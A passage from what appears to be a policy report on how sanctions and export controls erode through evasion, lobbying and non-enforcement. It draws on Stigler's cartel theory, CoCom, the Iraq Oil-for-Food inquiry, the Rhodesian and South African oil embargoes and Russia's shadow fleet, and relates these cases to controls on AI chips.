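Buyers also affect detection. With ten sellers and 400 customers instead of 100, the cheat can take only 2.4% from each competitor, because random changes average out over more customers. But new customers make cheating much easier, since they have no usual supplier and nobody can say whom they should have bought from. If the number of customers grows by 1% each period, the cheat in the ten-seller example can safely win enough of the new ones to add about 6% to its sales. If the rate is 10%, it can add about 17%.

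A blacklisted buyer can return as a new company, which is a serious problem for export controls. Lind and Mastanduno cite a study in which US officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days. Officials may take years to uncover it.

Stigler also considered how likely it is that news of a secret deal leaks out. If the chance of a leak is *p* for each customer and the seller makes secret deals with *n* customers, the chance of at least one leak is

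1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each customer has a 1% chance of revealing a secret discount, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 customers and 99.996% with 1,000. Cartels therefore have the most trouble detecting secret discounts to a few large buyers. By the same reasoning, a company that makes one big illegal sale may be harder to catch than one that makes hundreds of small ones. This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, and it gives only the chance that somebody finds out. Anyone who tracks tankers can see that sanctioned oil is moving, for instance, but to enforce the sanctions, officials also need to find out who owns the ship and the cargo.

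Members of a cartel want the agreement to last, and a member that cheats takes business directly from the others. A chip company that obeys an export control also has a reason to report a competitor that breaks it, but it may want the control abolished. A cartel's customers sometimes reveal a discount to get other sellers to match it, while a sanctions-breaker's customers usually want to keep the deal secret. Governments are closest to the cartel's position when many firms benefit from strict enforcement, and few firms do under either oil sanctions or chip controls.

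Even for cartels, Stigler thought his evidence supported the theory only weakly. He compared 17 industries and found no relationship between concentration and profitability until the four largest firms produced about 80% of the output. If that figure is a rough guide, detection may not become much easier as an industry shrinks from 100 firms to 20, and the enforcer may benefit only when very few firms remain.

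Firms can also act together politically more easily when there are so few of them. Stigler expected collusion to be easiest where firms can agree on a clear common policy, and gave favourable legislation as an example. The four firms in the previous section's example might therefore agree to split the cost of the extra lobbying that none would pay for alone.

### Why the trader cheats and the large firm lobbies

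In the same example, each of the 10,000 traders would gain $1 million a year if the restriction disappeared, and a trader who evades it gains the same amount. Suppose an evader has a 5% chance of being fined $5 million and keeps the profit either way. The expected fine is $250,000, which leaves an expected gain of $750,000, so the trader evades.

Each of the four large firms would gain $2.5 billion by evading. But suppose officials check each firm's accounts, former employees talk to journalists, and a firm that evades has a 60% chance of being caught. Being caught would cost it $20 billion in fines and lost business elsewhere. The expected loss is $12 billion, far more than the gain, so each firm complies and lobbies for relief instead.

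In general, evasion pays if

*g* > *q* × *L*,

where *g* is the gain, *q* is the probability of punishment and *L* is the loss if punished. Deterring the trader would take a probability above 20%, while 12.5% is enough for the large firm. If the large firm faced only the trader's 5% risk, its expected loss would be $1 billion and it would evade as well. So the size of a company doesn't make it law-abiding in this example. It complies because officials are likely to catch it and because it has a great deal to lose.

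Officials could try to deter the traders with higher fines instead. At a 5% risk of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $20 million, and many small traders couldn't pay that. They could close the company without paying and open another one. If all 10,000 evaded, officials would punish about 500 a year, which might look like vigorous enforcement while almost all of the trade continued.

A large firm can't disappear in this way, but the government may be reluctant to impose a $20 billion loss on a company that employs many voters and that it regards as a national asset. Bapat and Kwon's argument about enforcement also applies here. If officials still catch the firm 60% of the time but punish it in only one out of five of those cases, the chance of punishment falls to 12%. The expected loss is then $2.4 billion, slightly less than the gain from evading, so the firm no longer has a reason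 to comply.

The example also shows that premise 4 is not true in general. Evasion by the traders means the restriction stops almost nothing from the first year, while lobbying by the firms leaves it fully effective until they win. A campaign that raises the probability of relief by one percentage point causes, on average, 1% of the erosion that complete evasion would cause.

Over time, lobbying can weaken a restriction more than evasion does. If the firms have a 10% chance of winning full relief each year, and nobody reverses it, the restriction has a 65% chance of being gone within ten years. A regime that steadily loses 30% of the trade to evasion does worse than the lobbied one for the first three years and better from the fourth. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible where governments grant relief often or keep evasion fairly low. The calculation would change if relief were partial or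 if governments reversed it.

### Paying firms to accept a restriction

When an industry has few firms, a government may be able to offer them something in return for accepting a restriction. The best-known success of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter.

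DuPont opposed regulation for years. It had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but cut the research back around 1980, because customers wouldn't pay more for a new chemical while cheap CFCs were on sale. In 1986 it began to support international limits. The Protocol, signed the next year, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

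By then the science was stronger, and American producers feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave the market to their European competitors. An international rule would bind those competitors too. It would also create demand for substitutes, which were harder to make and could sell at a higher price. DuPont was well placed to supply them, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of selling substitutes mattered, since DuPont had none ready for large-scale sale in 1986, but the company had much less to fear from a ban if it could sell substitutes afterward.

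Payments helped bring in other producers. From 1990 a multilateral fund paid for the transition in developing countries, including closing CFC plants in China and India. Paying for closures is practical when there are few plants and inspectors can check that each has shut. Paying 10,000 traders to stop would be much harder, partly because new ones could enter the business to claim the money.

The treaty also had trouble with evasion, mostly after the large producers had complied. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them legally, often with papers describing them as recycled. Emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found small foam manufacturers using it. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Neither episode stopped the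 treaty from eliminating nearly all CFC production.

Chipmakers have no equally good substitute to sell. A new coolant can keep food cold without damaging the ozone layer, so it meets the customer's needs without undermining the ozone treaty. Someone buying an AI chip wants computing power, which is what the control is supposed to withhold. Nvidia could sell China a weaker chip such as the H20, but the better it meets the customer's needs, the less the control achieves.

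Governments have other ways to compensate chip companies. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offers them support, but Lind and Mastanduno note that companies that take it must not significantly expand their chip manufacturing in China. Such payments can win over manufacturers that want to build American factories, but they do less for a company that designs chips and has others make them. The market may compensate a designer instead. If customers elsewhere want more chips than the designer can get made, it can sell them the chips it can't sell to China, and the control costs it very little until the shortage ends.

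DuPont's preference for a rule that covered its competitors is the part of the CFC story that best fits limits on AI training. OpenAI gave a similar reason for common standards after it paused work on its most capable models. A developer could accept a limit more easily if all its serious rivals had to stop at the same point, but a company that sells chips to all of them would lose sales whichever developer was ahead. The chip seller might sell hardware that helps inspectors verify the limit, but nobody knows whether that would make up for the lost sales.

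### CoCom as a test

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, offers a long historical test of whether enforcement is easy when few countries and firms are involved. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. It never had more than 17 members, and some of the most advanced equipment had only a few possible suppliers.

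CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, according to Lind and Mastanduno, when its members had settled on a narrow list of goods with military significance. Its problems grew in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved. Members could ask for an exception if, for example, an item was unlikely to have a military use, and during this period they obtained thousands a year. In one case, the Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some members sometimes ignored the rules.

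This led to the most famous breach. Toshiba Machine of Japan refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment there in breach of the rules. Lind and Mastanduno report that France later defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied equipment that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter propellers. Submarines fitted with them were much harder for NATO to track.

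Both companies were large and well known, yet the breach didn't become a public scandal until 1987, years after the sale. One possible reason, based on Stigler's formula, is that a single large contract with a single customer created few chances for a leak. The export papers described a simpler machine. An insider at the trading company that arranged the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

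Punishing the companies was difficult too. In 1987 the US Senate voted by 92 to 5 to bar all products of the two corporate groups from the American market for at least two years. Toshiba lobbied hard against this, with support from American companies that depended on its components. The law that Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. For three years it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, while the parent companies lost only US government contracts, with some exceptions. Toshiba's size made it a tempting target for Congress, but it also meant that a harsh penalty would hurt many Americans.

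The French sales may matter more for premise 4 than the Toshiba sale. Members of a small group notice who is contributing, as Olson pointed out, so they also notice when somebody stops. Each exception gave other governments a precedent for requesting their own, and a company that had been obeying the rules began breaking them because one breach had gone unpunished. In this case relaxation seems to have led to evasion, so the two forms of erosion aren't simply alternatives.

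Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about the whole record. They argue that control lists tend to grow, that longer lists are harder to enforce and that allies then become less willing to cooperate. In the 1980s, for instance, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that shops all over the world were selling. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired came through its intelligence services, by open or secret means. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its planned economy was bad at using and spreading the technology it obtained.

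The growth of CoCom's list of controlled goods also complicates the test. CoCom had few suppliers of the best milling machines but a great many suppliers of ordinary computers. Adding goods that many firms supply can make the enforcer's task harder even if no new member joins and no existing company changes its behaviour. Some of the extra leakage in the 1980s may have come from trying to control more goods rather than from controlling the original ones less well.

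Lind and Mastanduno also give some of the evidence for a more favourable reading. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology in detail, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was not a neutral judge of his own programme, but his estimate is compatible with a great deal of smuggling, because a rival that has to steal a machine usually gets it later and without the manufacturer's help.

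The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. This supports the pessimists' view that the lead was shrinking, though the department was arguing for tighter controls and had a reason to stress the damage. Even by its figures, the Soviet Union was still several years behind after more than three decades of the embargo. The figures don't separate CoCom's contribution to the remaining gap from that of Soviet planning.

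CoCom therefore lost effectiveness over decades, more slowly than one might expect if a small group of suppliers could easily get its way. One likely reason is that its members had little to gain from defecting. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of their total trade, and the Soviet Union was an obvious military threat to most of them. By contrast, Lind and Mastanduno describe China as the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which supply important parts of the chip industry. The US government has already given TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to send some restricted technology to their own factories in China. The 45 years that CoCom lasted are therefore only weak evidence about how a similar group of suppliers will act when its members have much more to gain from defecting.

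## Iraq's oil embargo and those who profited from breaking it

According to premise 1, many actors share the gains from breaking oil sanctions. This is usually hard to check because smugglers don't publish accounts, but records exist for the United Nations embargo on Iraq, which lasted from 1990 to 2003. In 2004 the UN set up an inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. His investigators obtained the Iraqi oil ministry's records of its sales outside the rules and of which companies had made secret payments.

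### The embargo and the Oil-for-Food Programme

The Security Council banned trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The 661 Committee, named after the resolution's number and made up of diplomats from all the Council's members, supervised the ban. It decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

The Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in December 1996, let Iraq sell oil again if buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Iraq could spend the money only on food, medicine and other approved purposes. Under the Programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005).

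Iraq could choose its own customers, which let it reward its friends. It favoured companies from Russia, France and China, three permanent members of the Security Council that were more sympathetic to ending the sanctions than Britain or the United States. It also gave oil allocations, or rights to buy a certain amount of oil, to politicians, journalists and campaigners who might help to end the sanctions. These people generally had no use for the oil themselves, so they passed their rights to oil traders and took a commission.

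Iraq also began to demand secret payments. From mid-1999 it charged inflated inland transport fees to companies that delivered goods by sea. In 2000 it told oil buyers to pay a surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel, into Iraqi accounts abroad or in cash at Iraqi embassies. That year it also began requiring companies that sold it goods to pay a kickback of about 10% of the contract price. The companies added the kickback to their prices, so the money came out of the UN account and they kept their normal profit.

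Iraq collected about 87% of the surcharges it levied. It dealt with well over a hundred companies, but they all had to load their oil at terminals that Iraq supplied, and a company that fell behind on its payments usually couldn't load any more. An enforcer can apparently manage a large number of firms if it controls a place they all have to use.

### How the money divided

Iraq made much more illicit money by selling oil outside the Programme. Most of this oil went to neighbouring states under trade agreements known as protocols, and private smugglers took the rest. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) estimates Iraq's illicit income from each channel between 1991 and 2003. The table adds each channel's share of the total and, from the inquiry's later report, the number of companies.

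| Channel | Other parties | Iraq's income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sales to Jordan | One state | $5,976 million | 46.7% |
| Oil sales to Syria | One state | $3,132 million | 24.5% |
| Kickbacks and transport fees on goods | 2,253 companies | $1,583 million | 12.4% |
| Private border trade in oil | Unknown number of buyers | $1,030 million | 8.0% |
| Oil sales to Turkey | One state | $807 million | 6.3% |
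| Surcharges on Programme oil | 139 companies | $229 million | 1.8% |
| Oil sales to Egypt | One state | $45 million | 0.3% |
| Total | | $12,802 million | 100% |

Jordan and Syria account for 71% of the money. The companies in the table outnumber the four governments by hundreds to one, but payments on their contracts make up 14% of the total. A 2004 CIA investigation, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, reached similar totals of $10.9 billion from smuggling and $1.7 billion from kickbacks and surcharges.

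Payments by companies were also concentrated. The inquiry studied 23 companies or groups in detail and linked their contracts to more than $500 million in kickbacks, about a third of the total. The other 2,200 or so companies averaged roughly half a million dollars each. In late 2000, when Iraq tried to impose a surcharge of 50 cents a barrel, many of its regular oil customers stopped buying. Four traders (Bayoil, Taurus, Vitol and Glencore) then financed 61% of the oil sold in the next phase of the Programme, mostly through little-known intermediaries. All four denied knowingly paying surcharges, and the inquiry cautions that a company may not have known about a payment on its contract.

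These figures show what Iraq received, but its neighbours gained mainly by buying oil cheaply. The inquiry calculates that Iraq charged $5.3 billion for the 326 million barrels of crude it sold outside the Programme between January 2000 and March 2003, and that this oil would have fetched $7.1 billion at Programme prices. The buyers saved about $1.8 billion, or $5.50 a barrel. If Syria's share of that saving matched its 47% share of illicit oil sales in those years, it gained more than $800 million.

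The traders' profits are harder to estimate. In April 2001, Iraqi crude sold under the Programme cost over $4 a barrel less than a comparable grade. A trader that kept 50 cents of that discount per barrel on a cargo of two million barrels would have made $1 million.

On this evidence, premise 1 is right about the number of participants but wrong about the money. Jordan's interest was concentrated, since it had enough at stake to press for relief alone. Many Jordanians benefited from the cheap fuel but would never have lobbied for it individually. Their government could send an ambassador to argue for all of them. A state can therefore turn a diffuse interest among its citizens into a concentrated one.

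Premise 1 also leaves out Iraq itself, which had more at stake than any of its customers. The oil allocations worked much like Olson's selective incentives, because only Iraq's supporters received them. It's doubtful that they gained Iraq much influence. Iraq gave oil contracts to American companies, hoping to soften US policy, then gave the oil to Russian companies when the policy didn't change. France received a lot of Iraqi business but still joined Britain in proposing stricter checks on oil buyers.

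### How the embargo weakened

The embargo weakened through evasion, relaxation and non-enforcement, often at the same time.

| Date | Event | Form of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | The 661 Committee "takes note" of Jordan's oil imports without authorising them | Non-enforcement |
| From 1996 | The Committee postpones Turkey's request to trade with Iraq for years, then drops it while the trade continues | Non-enforcement |
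| December 1996 | Oil-for-Food begins | Relaxation |
| June 1998 | The Council lets Iraq buy spare parts for its oil industry | Relaxation |
| Mid-1999 | Iraq starts charging suppliers secret transport fees | Evasion |
| December 1999 | The Council removes the limit on Iraq's oil sales | Relaxation |
| January 2000 | Turkey agrees a formal trade protocol with Iraq | Evasion |
| August to November 2000 | Iraq introduces surcharges and general kickbacks | Evasion |
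| November 2000 | Iraq and Syria reopen an old pipeline, and the Committee can't even agree to send Syria a letter about it | Evasion, then non-enforcement |
| October 2001 | Britain and the United States change how the Committee approves oil prices | None (tightening) |
| May 2002 | The Council exempts more civilian goods from the Committee's review | Relaxation |
| Early 2003 | Jordan buys 7.7 million smuggled barrels, with American help | Evasion and non-enforcement |

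Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the "taking note" of Jordan's imports was close to an informal waiver, and the inquiry describes the trade's legal status as uncertain.

Relaxing the embargo released far more oil than evading it did. In 1992 Iraq had only about 36 million barrels to sell abroad, all outside the rules. In 2000 it sold about 704 million barrels through the Oil-for-Food Programme and had another 105 million available for illicit sales. Concern about hunger in Iraq was the main reason for the Programme, so lobbying by oil companies played little part in relaxing the embargo.

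Saddam Hussein gained more from a barrel of oil sold illicitly than from a licensed one, because he could spend the proceeds as he liked. During the Programme, about $10.2 billion of roughly $73 billion in oil revenue, or 14%, escaped UN control. Premise 4 looks doubtful, at least for this embargo. Lawful relief reopened most of the trade but left the UN in control of most of the revenue.

Evasion also grew quickly after 1999. About 9% of Iraq's available exports went outside the Programme in 1998 and 1999, 13% in 2000 and 25% in 2002. Relaxing the sanctions probably contributed, because better equipment let Iraq produce more oil, and it could send the spare oil to Syria.

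The tightening of October 2001 reduced the surcharges. The Committee had been approving oil prices before tankers loaded, which let Iraq propose prices low enough to leave buyers a margin for paying a surcharge. Britain and the United States began withholding approval until after loading, when they could see the true market price. Russia and China objected, but under the consensus rule they couldn't force an approval. The margin shrank, buyers lost interest, and Iraq abandoned the surcharges in September 2002. The measure worked against many buyers without identifying any of them, though the Programme's oil sales also fell from 620 million barrels in 2001 to 462 million in 2002.

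Sales outside the Programme hardly changed in volume that year. Britain and the United States had therefore reduced the smallest of the main channels, while trade with the neighbouring states continued. The UN also seems to have been lenient with companies that sold goods to Iraq, so it did not simply treat small companies firmly and states leniently. The UN office that ran the Programme sent the 661 Committee at least 70 customs reports with concerns about the prices of goods, but members seem to have held up only one of those contracts. Prices were also harder to judge for goods than for oil, since a truck or a medical device has no single market price.

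BNP, the French bank that held the UN account, could have been another control point. It or one of its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit for the oil purchases. BNP could often see which large trader was behind a little-known buyer, but those traders were its clients and sometimes asked it to keep their role confidential. The inquiry found no evidence that BNP approved of surcharge payments, but criticised it for failing to look into them.

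The Council lifted the embargo in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam Hussein's government.

### Why the Security Council tolerated the neighbours' trade

Jordan had a strong case for leniency. By 1990 it bought more than 85% of its crude oil from Iraq, and it told the Security Council that full compliance would cost it at least $1.5 billion a year. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Jordan's ambassador argued that no state should have to commit "economic suicide". The UN Charter lets states with such problems consult the Council but doesn't entitle them to compensation. The 661 Committee appealed to other countries to help Jordan, and soon stopped objecting to its imports of Iraqi oil.

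The United States also had political reasons to tolerate the trade with Jordan and Turkey, both its partners in the region. American and British aircraft patrolling northern Iraq flew from a Turkish base. Russia and France were equally reluctant to act against Syria. The consensus rule let each side block action against its friends, and from 2002, when it joined the Council, Syria could block action against itself.

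These exceptions made it harder to restore the embargo. In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed to bring all of Iraq's border trade under UN control. China, France and Russia opposed this, as did the neighbouring states, which were used to trading freely. Tolerating one country's trade had weakened the case for stopping another's, as had happened when CoCom's members granted each other exceptions.

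The neighbours had another reason to resist the proposal. Iraq sold them cheap oil partly because the embargo limited its other options, so they would have lost the discount if the embargo had ended or if the UN had enforced it. People who profit from breaking a sanction may therefore press for non-enforcement without asking for repeal.

### States that break sanctions for profit or politics

Jordan and Syria fit a wider pattern. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early analyses more than 60 years of US sanctions and blames their high failure rate mainly on other countries that trade with the target or give it aid. He treats trade and aid separately because governments usually have different reasons for each.

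Profit is the main motive for trade-based sanctions busting. Sanctions leave the target short of suppliers and customers, so companies elsewhere can charge it more for goods or buy its exports for less. Early's main example is the United Arab Emirates, whose traders supplied Iran with goods it couldn't buy directly from the United States. Aid-based sanctions busting costs the helper money, so a government needs a political reason to do it, such as the Soviet Union's interest in keeping a friendly government in Cuba. Early expects governments to prefer trade where it's possible.

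In an earlier study of 77 sanctions cases between 1950 and 1990, Early found strong support for the commercial explanation, as countries with close economic ties to the target were more likely to break sanctions. His book also reports that some of the worst offenders are close American allies, possibly because Washington is reluctant to punish them. Jordan and Turkey would both be examples.

Early concludes in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant outside support. Some of the causation may run the other way, since traders and allied governments have more reason to invest in a target that looks likely to hold out. Early also measures success by whether the target changes its policy, while this report measures it by how much trade is blocked, and a sanction can block most trade without changing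 the target's policy.

Aid to a sanctioned country fits poorly with premise 1, which assumes that people break sanctions for profit. One rich government with a political motive may support the target at a loss, and even a large number of small traders may not have the same effect. Sanctions-busting through trade fits the premise better, but one or two countries with the right border, port or pipeline can still take the largest share.

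### Rhodesia

A handful of companies supplied Rhodesia's oil. The country's white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. Britain banned oil supplies the next month, and the UN Security Council imposed a binding oil embargo a year later. For about nine years the Royal Navy patrolled the approaches to Beira, a port in Mozambique with a pipeline to Rhodesia's refinery. Oil still arrived by rail through another Mozambican port and overland from South Africa.

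Five international groups had supplied almost the entire Rhodesian market before the embargo. Shell and BP, which had a joint business in the region, held about half of it. Their local subsidiaries continued to supply Rhodesia through South African intermediaries. BP was therefore helping to break an embargo imposed by one of its major shareholders, the British government.

The barrister Thomas Bingham and the accountant S. M. Gray investigated the supply of oil to Rhodesia for the British government and reported in 1978. They described a swap, begun in 1968, in which the South African subsidiary of the French company Total supplied Shell and BP's Rhodesian customers, and Shell and BP gave Total the same amount of oil in South Africa. British ministers could then say that no British company was supplying Rhodesia, although the country received just as much oil as before. Company executives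 had told the government about the arrangement. It lapsed a few years later, and Shell and BP's own subsidiaries resumed supplying Rhodesia. British prosecutors eventually decided not to bring charges.

The breach was easy to detect because there were only a few firms to watch, as the theory of detection predicts, but detection didn't stop it. An effective embargo would have meant restricting oil to South Africa, and Britain wasn't prepared to risk its large trade with that country. Shell and BP kept the business because the embargo wasn't enforced, so they didn't need to campaign for its repeal.

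### South Africa

South Africa also faced an oil embargo. Arab exporters cut off supplies in 1973. Iran then became its main supplier, but stopped selling to it after the 1979 revolution. Many other producers banned sales, but the Security Council never made the embargo binding on all states.

The South African government turned to independent traders who were willing to work in secret. The most important included Marc Rich, the Dutch trader John Deuss and the German company Marimpex. Tankers hid their destinations, and the Shipping Research Bureau, a small group in Amsterdam, spent years matching ship movements to identify deliveries. South Africa's president, P. W. Botha, said in 1986 that his country had paid an extra 22 billion rand for oil between 1973 and 1984. Higher world prices make such figures hard to check, and traders received only part of the extra money, but South Africa evidently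 paid a considerable premium.

Rhodesia and South Africa show that the gains from breaking oil sanctions aren't always diffuse. Oil has many producers and buyers, so many parties could break the sanctions. How many of them profit depends on who controls the routes into the country and who is willing to take the risk. Moderately effective enforcement can concentrate the trade, because cautious companies leave, the price gap widens, and the few that remain earn more. The four traders in Iraq similarly took over when the regular customers withdrew.

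This makes premise 1 unreliable as a general rule, and Russia's current dependence on a few large buying countries is another reason to doubt it. But oil embargoes and AI chip controls may still differ in how much reason they give companies to lobby against them. South Africa's secret suppliers had little reason to lobby against the embargo because they would have lost their premium if it had ended, while a chip company that obeys an export control can recover its sales only if the government relaxes the rule.

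## Russian and Iranian oil: buyers, tankers and fuel prices

Jordan and Syria bought most of the oil that Iraq sold outside the UN's rules. Russia exported about 6 million barrels a day by sea in June 2026, according to *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Pavytska, Kravtsev and Petrenko, 2026), nearly three times what Iraq had available to sell abroad in 2000. Two countries also buy most of this oil, so the larger volume has not spread the gains from breaking the sanctions to more countries.

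### The buyers

China has bought about half of Russia's crude exports since late 2022, India 37% and Turkey 5%, according to Miyares's *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*. Miyares is a critic of recent US policy, but Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, similarly estimates that China and India buy around 80% of Russia's oil exports, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Grants Temporary Waiver to Allow India to Buy Russian Oil* (2026). India's share is less certain. The shipping association BIMCO puts it at about 25% of seaborne crude in 2025, according to Schuler's *U.S. Grants 30-Day Waiver Allowing India to Receive Russian Oil Cargoes* (2026).

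A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the buyers' shares. Using Miyares's figures,

0.50² + 0.37² + 0.05² ≈ 0.39.

The buyers are a concentrated interest. The market is as concentrated as one with two or three equal buyers (1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6).

A buyer's gain depends on the discount. S&P Global, a market-data company, put the price of Urals at $52.41 a barrel in October 2025. Brent, the international benchmark, averaged roughly $64 that month, about $12 more. A Suezmax, a common type of tanker, carries about a million barrels, so the gap was worth about $12 million per cargo.

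A refiner in India saves less than the full $12 million because the Urals price applies at a Russian port. The refiner must also pay for a long voyage and for traders and shipowners who charge extra for the risk. If the refiner keeps $4 a barrel, it saves $4 million on the cargo. Russia exported at least 3.8 million barrels of crude a day by sea in December 2025, according to S&P Global. If India took 37% of that all year, it would save about $2 billion at that rate.

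In the earlier lobbying example, spending $20 million raised the probability of success by one percentage point. At that price, a country that saves $2 billion a year would barely be willing to fund a campaign alone, but a refiner that makes a fifth of India's purchases would not. The Indian government can also send diplomats at very little cost.

But India, like Iraq's neighbours, wouldn't campaign for repeal, because repeal would end its discount. The discount can also disappear while the sanctions last. During the 2026 war with Iran, some Russian crude sold for up to $10 a barrel more than Brent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Energy Sanctions Dashboard*. Indian refiners still wanted it, because they had lost supplies from the Gulf.

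### Iran's customers in China

Iran sells nearly all its oil to China, mainly to independent refiners. These refiners are often called teapots, and many are in Shandong province. They do little business in dollars, so the threat of losing access to US banks worries them less than it would a large state oil company. Like India, they have little reason to lobby for an end to the sanctions.

The dozens of teapots all operate under the Chinese government, which the United States has been reluctant to confront. Past US administrations implicitly tolerated large flows of sanctioned oil to China to avoid a trade war, according to the Middle East Institute's *How Iran, China and Russia use the shadow fleet*. This non-enforcement owes more to China's power than to anything the refiners did. Even war hasn't stopped the trade completely. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime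 order more brazenly than ever* reports that some Iranian shadow tankers kept sailing in 2026 despite Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and a US blockade of Iranian ports.

### The tankers and their owners

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary because people count different things. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, puts it at about 1,600 ships, according to *From “bad-guy fleet” to “good-guy fleet”* (Vivdych, 2026). The shipbroker BRS estimated 1,140 oil tankers in August 2025. Both figures include ships that carry oil for Iran and other sanctioned countries. The KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) counts 862 ships that have carried Russian oil since the start of 2023.

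In June 2026, Russia used only 176 of the shadow fleet's tankers. Stopping those ships would have stopped Russia's shadow trade that month, though Russia could have brought in others. KSE also finds that a small number of ships carry a large share of the oil. The fleet is more concentrated than its size suggests, but its owners are hard to identify.

S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026) reports that tankers run by Chinese companies loaded 20.2 million barrels of Russian crude in June, compared with 18.7 million for Russian companies and 11.6 million for companies in the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese and Emirati totals had fallen since January, partly because countries such as Botswana and Madagascar had removed ships from their registers. Russian operators, whose ships generally fly the Russian flag, took over some of the trade.

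Greek shipowners also profited, sometimes by selling their tankers. Brooks and Harris (2025) found in *The race to sanction Russia's growing shadow fleet* that more than 40% of the ships that joined the shadow fleet came from sellers in the EU, especially Greece. An owner who has sold an old tanker at a good price has already made the profit and no longer needs to care whether the sanctions last. Owners who still carry Russian energy have a reason to seek sanctions relief, and one of them obtained it.

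That company is Dynagas, which ships liquefied natural gas (LNG). It has made about 17% of the more than 2,700 voyages carrying Russian LNG since February 2022, or roughly 460, according to data from the campaign group Urgewald in the Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog lists ships carrying Russian gas, blasts Trump sanctions waiver* (2026). The exemption Greece won in July lets Dynagas keep shipping Russian LNG to countries outside the EU after the EU's import ban begins in January 2027.

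Dynagas fits Olson's idea of a group of one, since it could expect most of the benefit from its exemption. It also had the support of a government with a veto, because EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. Seapeak, a British-based company with American owners, made about as many voyages but had no such support. A large stake may therefore matter less than access to someone who can block the decision.

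### The price cap's record

Two months after the $60 cap on crude took effect, the G7 and its partners added caps of $100 a barrel for diesel and other expensive products and $45 for cheap ones such as fuel oil. Insurers and shipowners usually don't see the contract between buyer and seller, so they rely on an attestation, a signed statement that the oil cost no more than the cap.

Russian oil kept flowing under the price cap, as intended. Seaborne exports stayed near 6 million barrels a day, and the cap limited Russia's profits most in its early stages, according to Brookings' *Why the US should sanction more Russian tankers*. Evasion then increased in two ways.

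Some traders broke the price cap while staying within the Western system. Two companies linked to a single businessman bought oil from the Russian producer Surgutneftegaz above the cap, earning the producer an extra $1.4 billion, according to an investigation by The Insider. False attestations make such sales hard to detect from a shipowner's records.

But most of the evasion involved moving the oil to ships outside the system. *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026) reports that the shadow fleet's share of tanker capacity at Russia's Baltic ports has risen from 25% to 70%. By January 2026, tankers with links to the G7 and its allies carried only 23% of Russia's crude.

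In February 2026, tankers insured by the main Western group of insurers carried 70% of Russia's refined product exports but only 30% of its crude exports, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and colleagues, 2026). A likely reason is that the $100 cap on diesel was usually above the market price, so traders could obey it without losing money, though this also means the cap achieved little.

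The gain from evading the crude cap rose sharply in 2026. In February, when the EU's cap fell to $44.10, a seller who evaded it would have gained about $8 a barrel, or $8 million on a million-barrel cargo. In April, Urals averaged $90.40, according to S&P Global, and the gain on the same size of cargo was about $46 million. The EU has decided to freeze its cap, which keeps the rule strict but also keeps evasion profitable as long as oil prices are high.

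### Listing individual tankers

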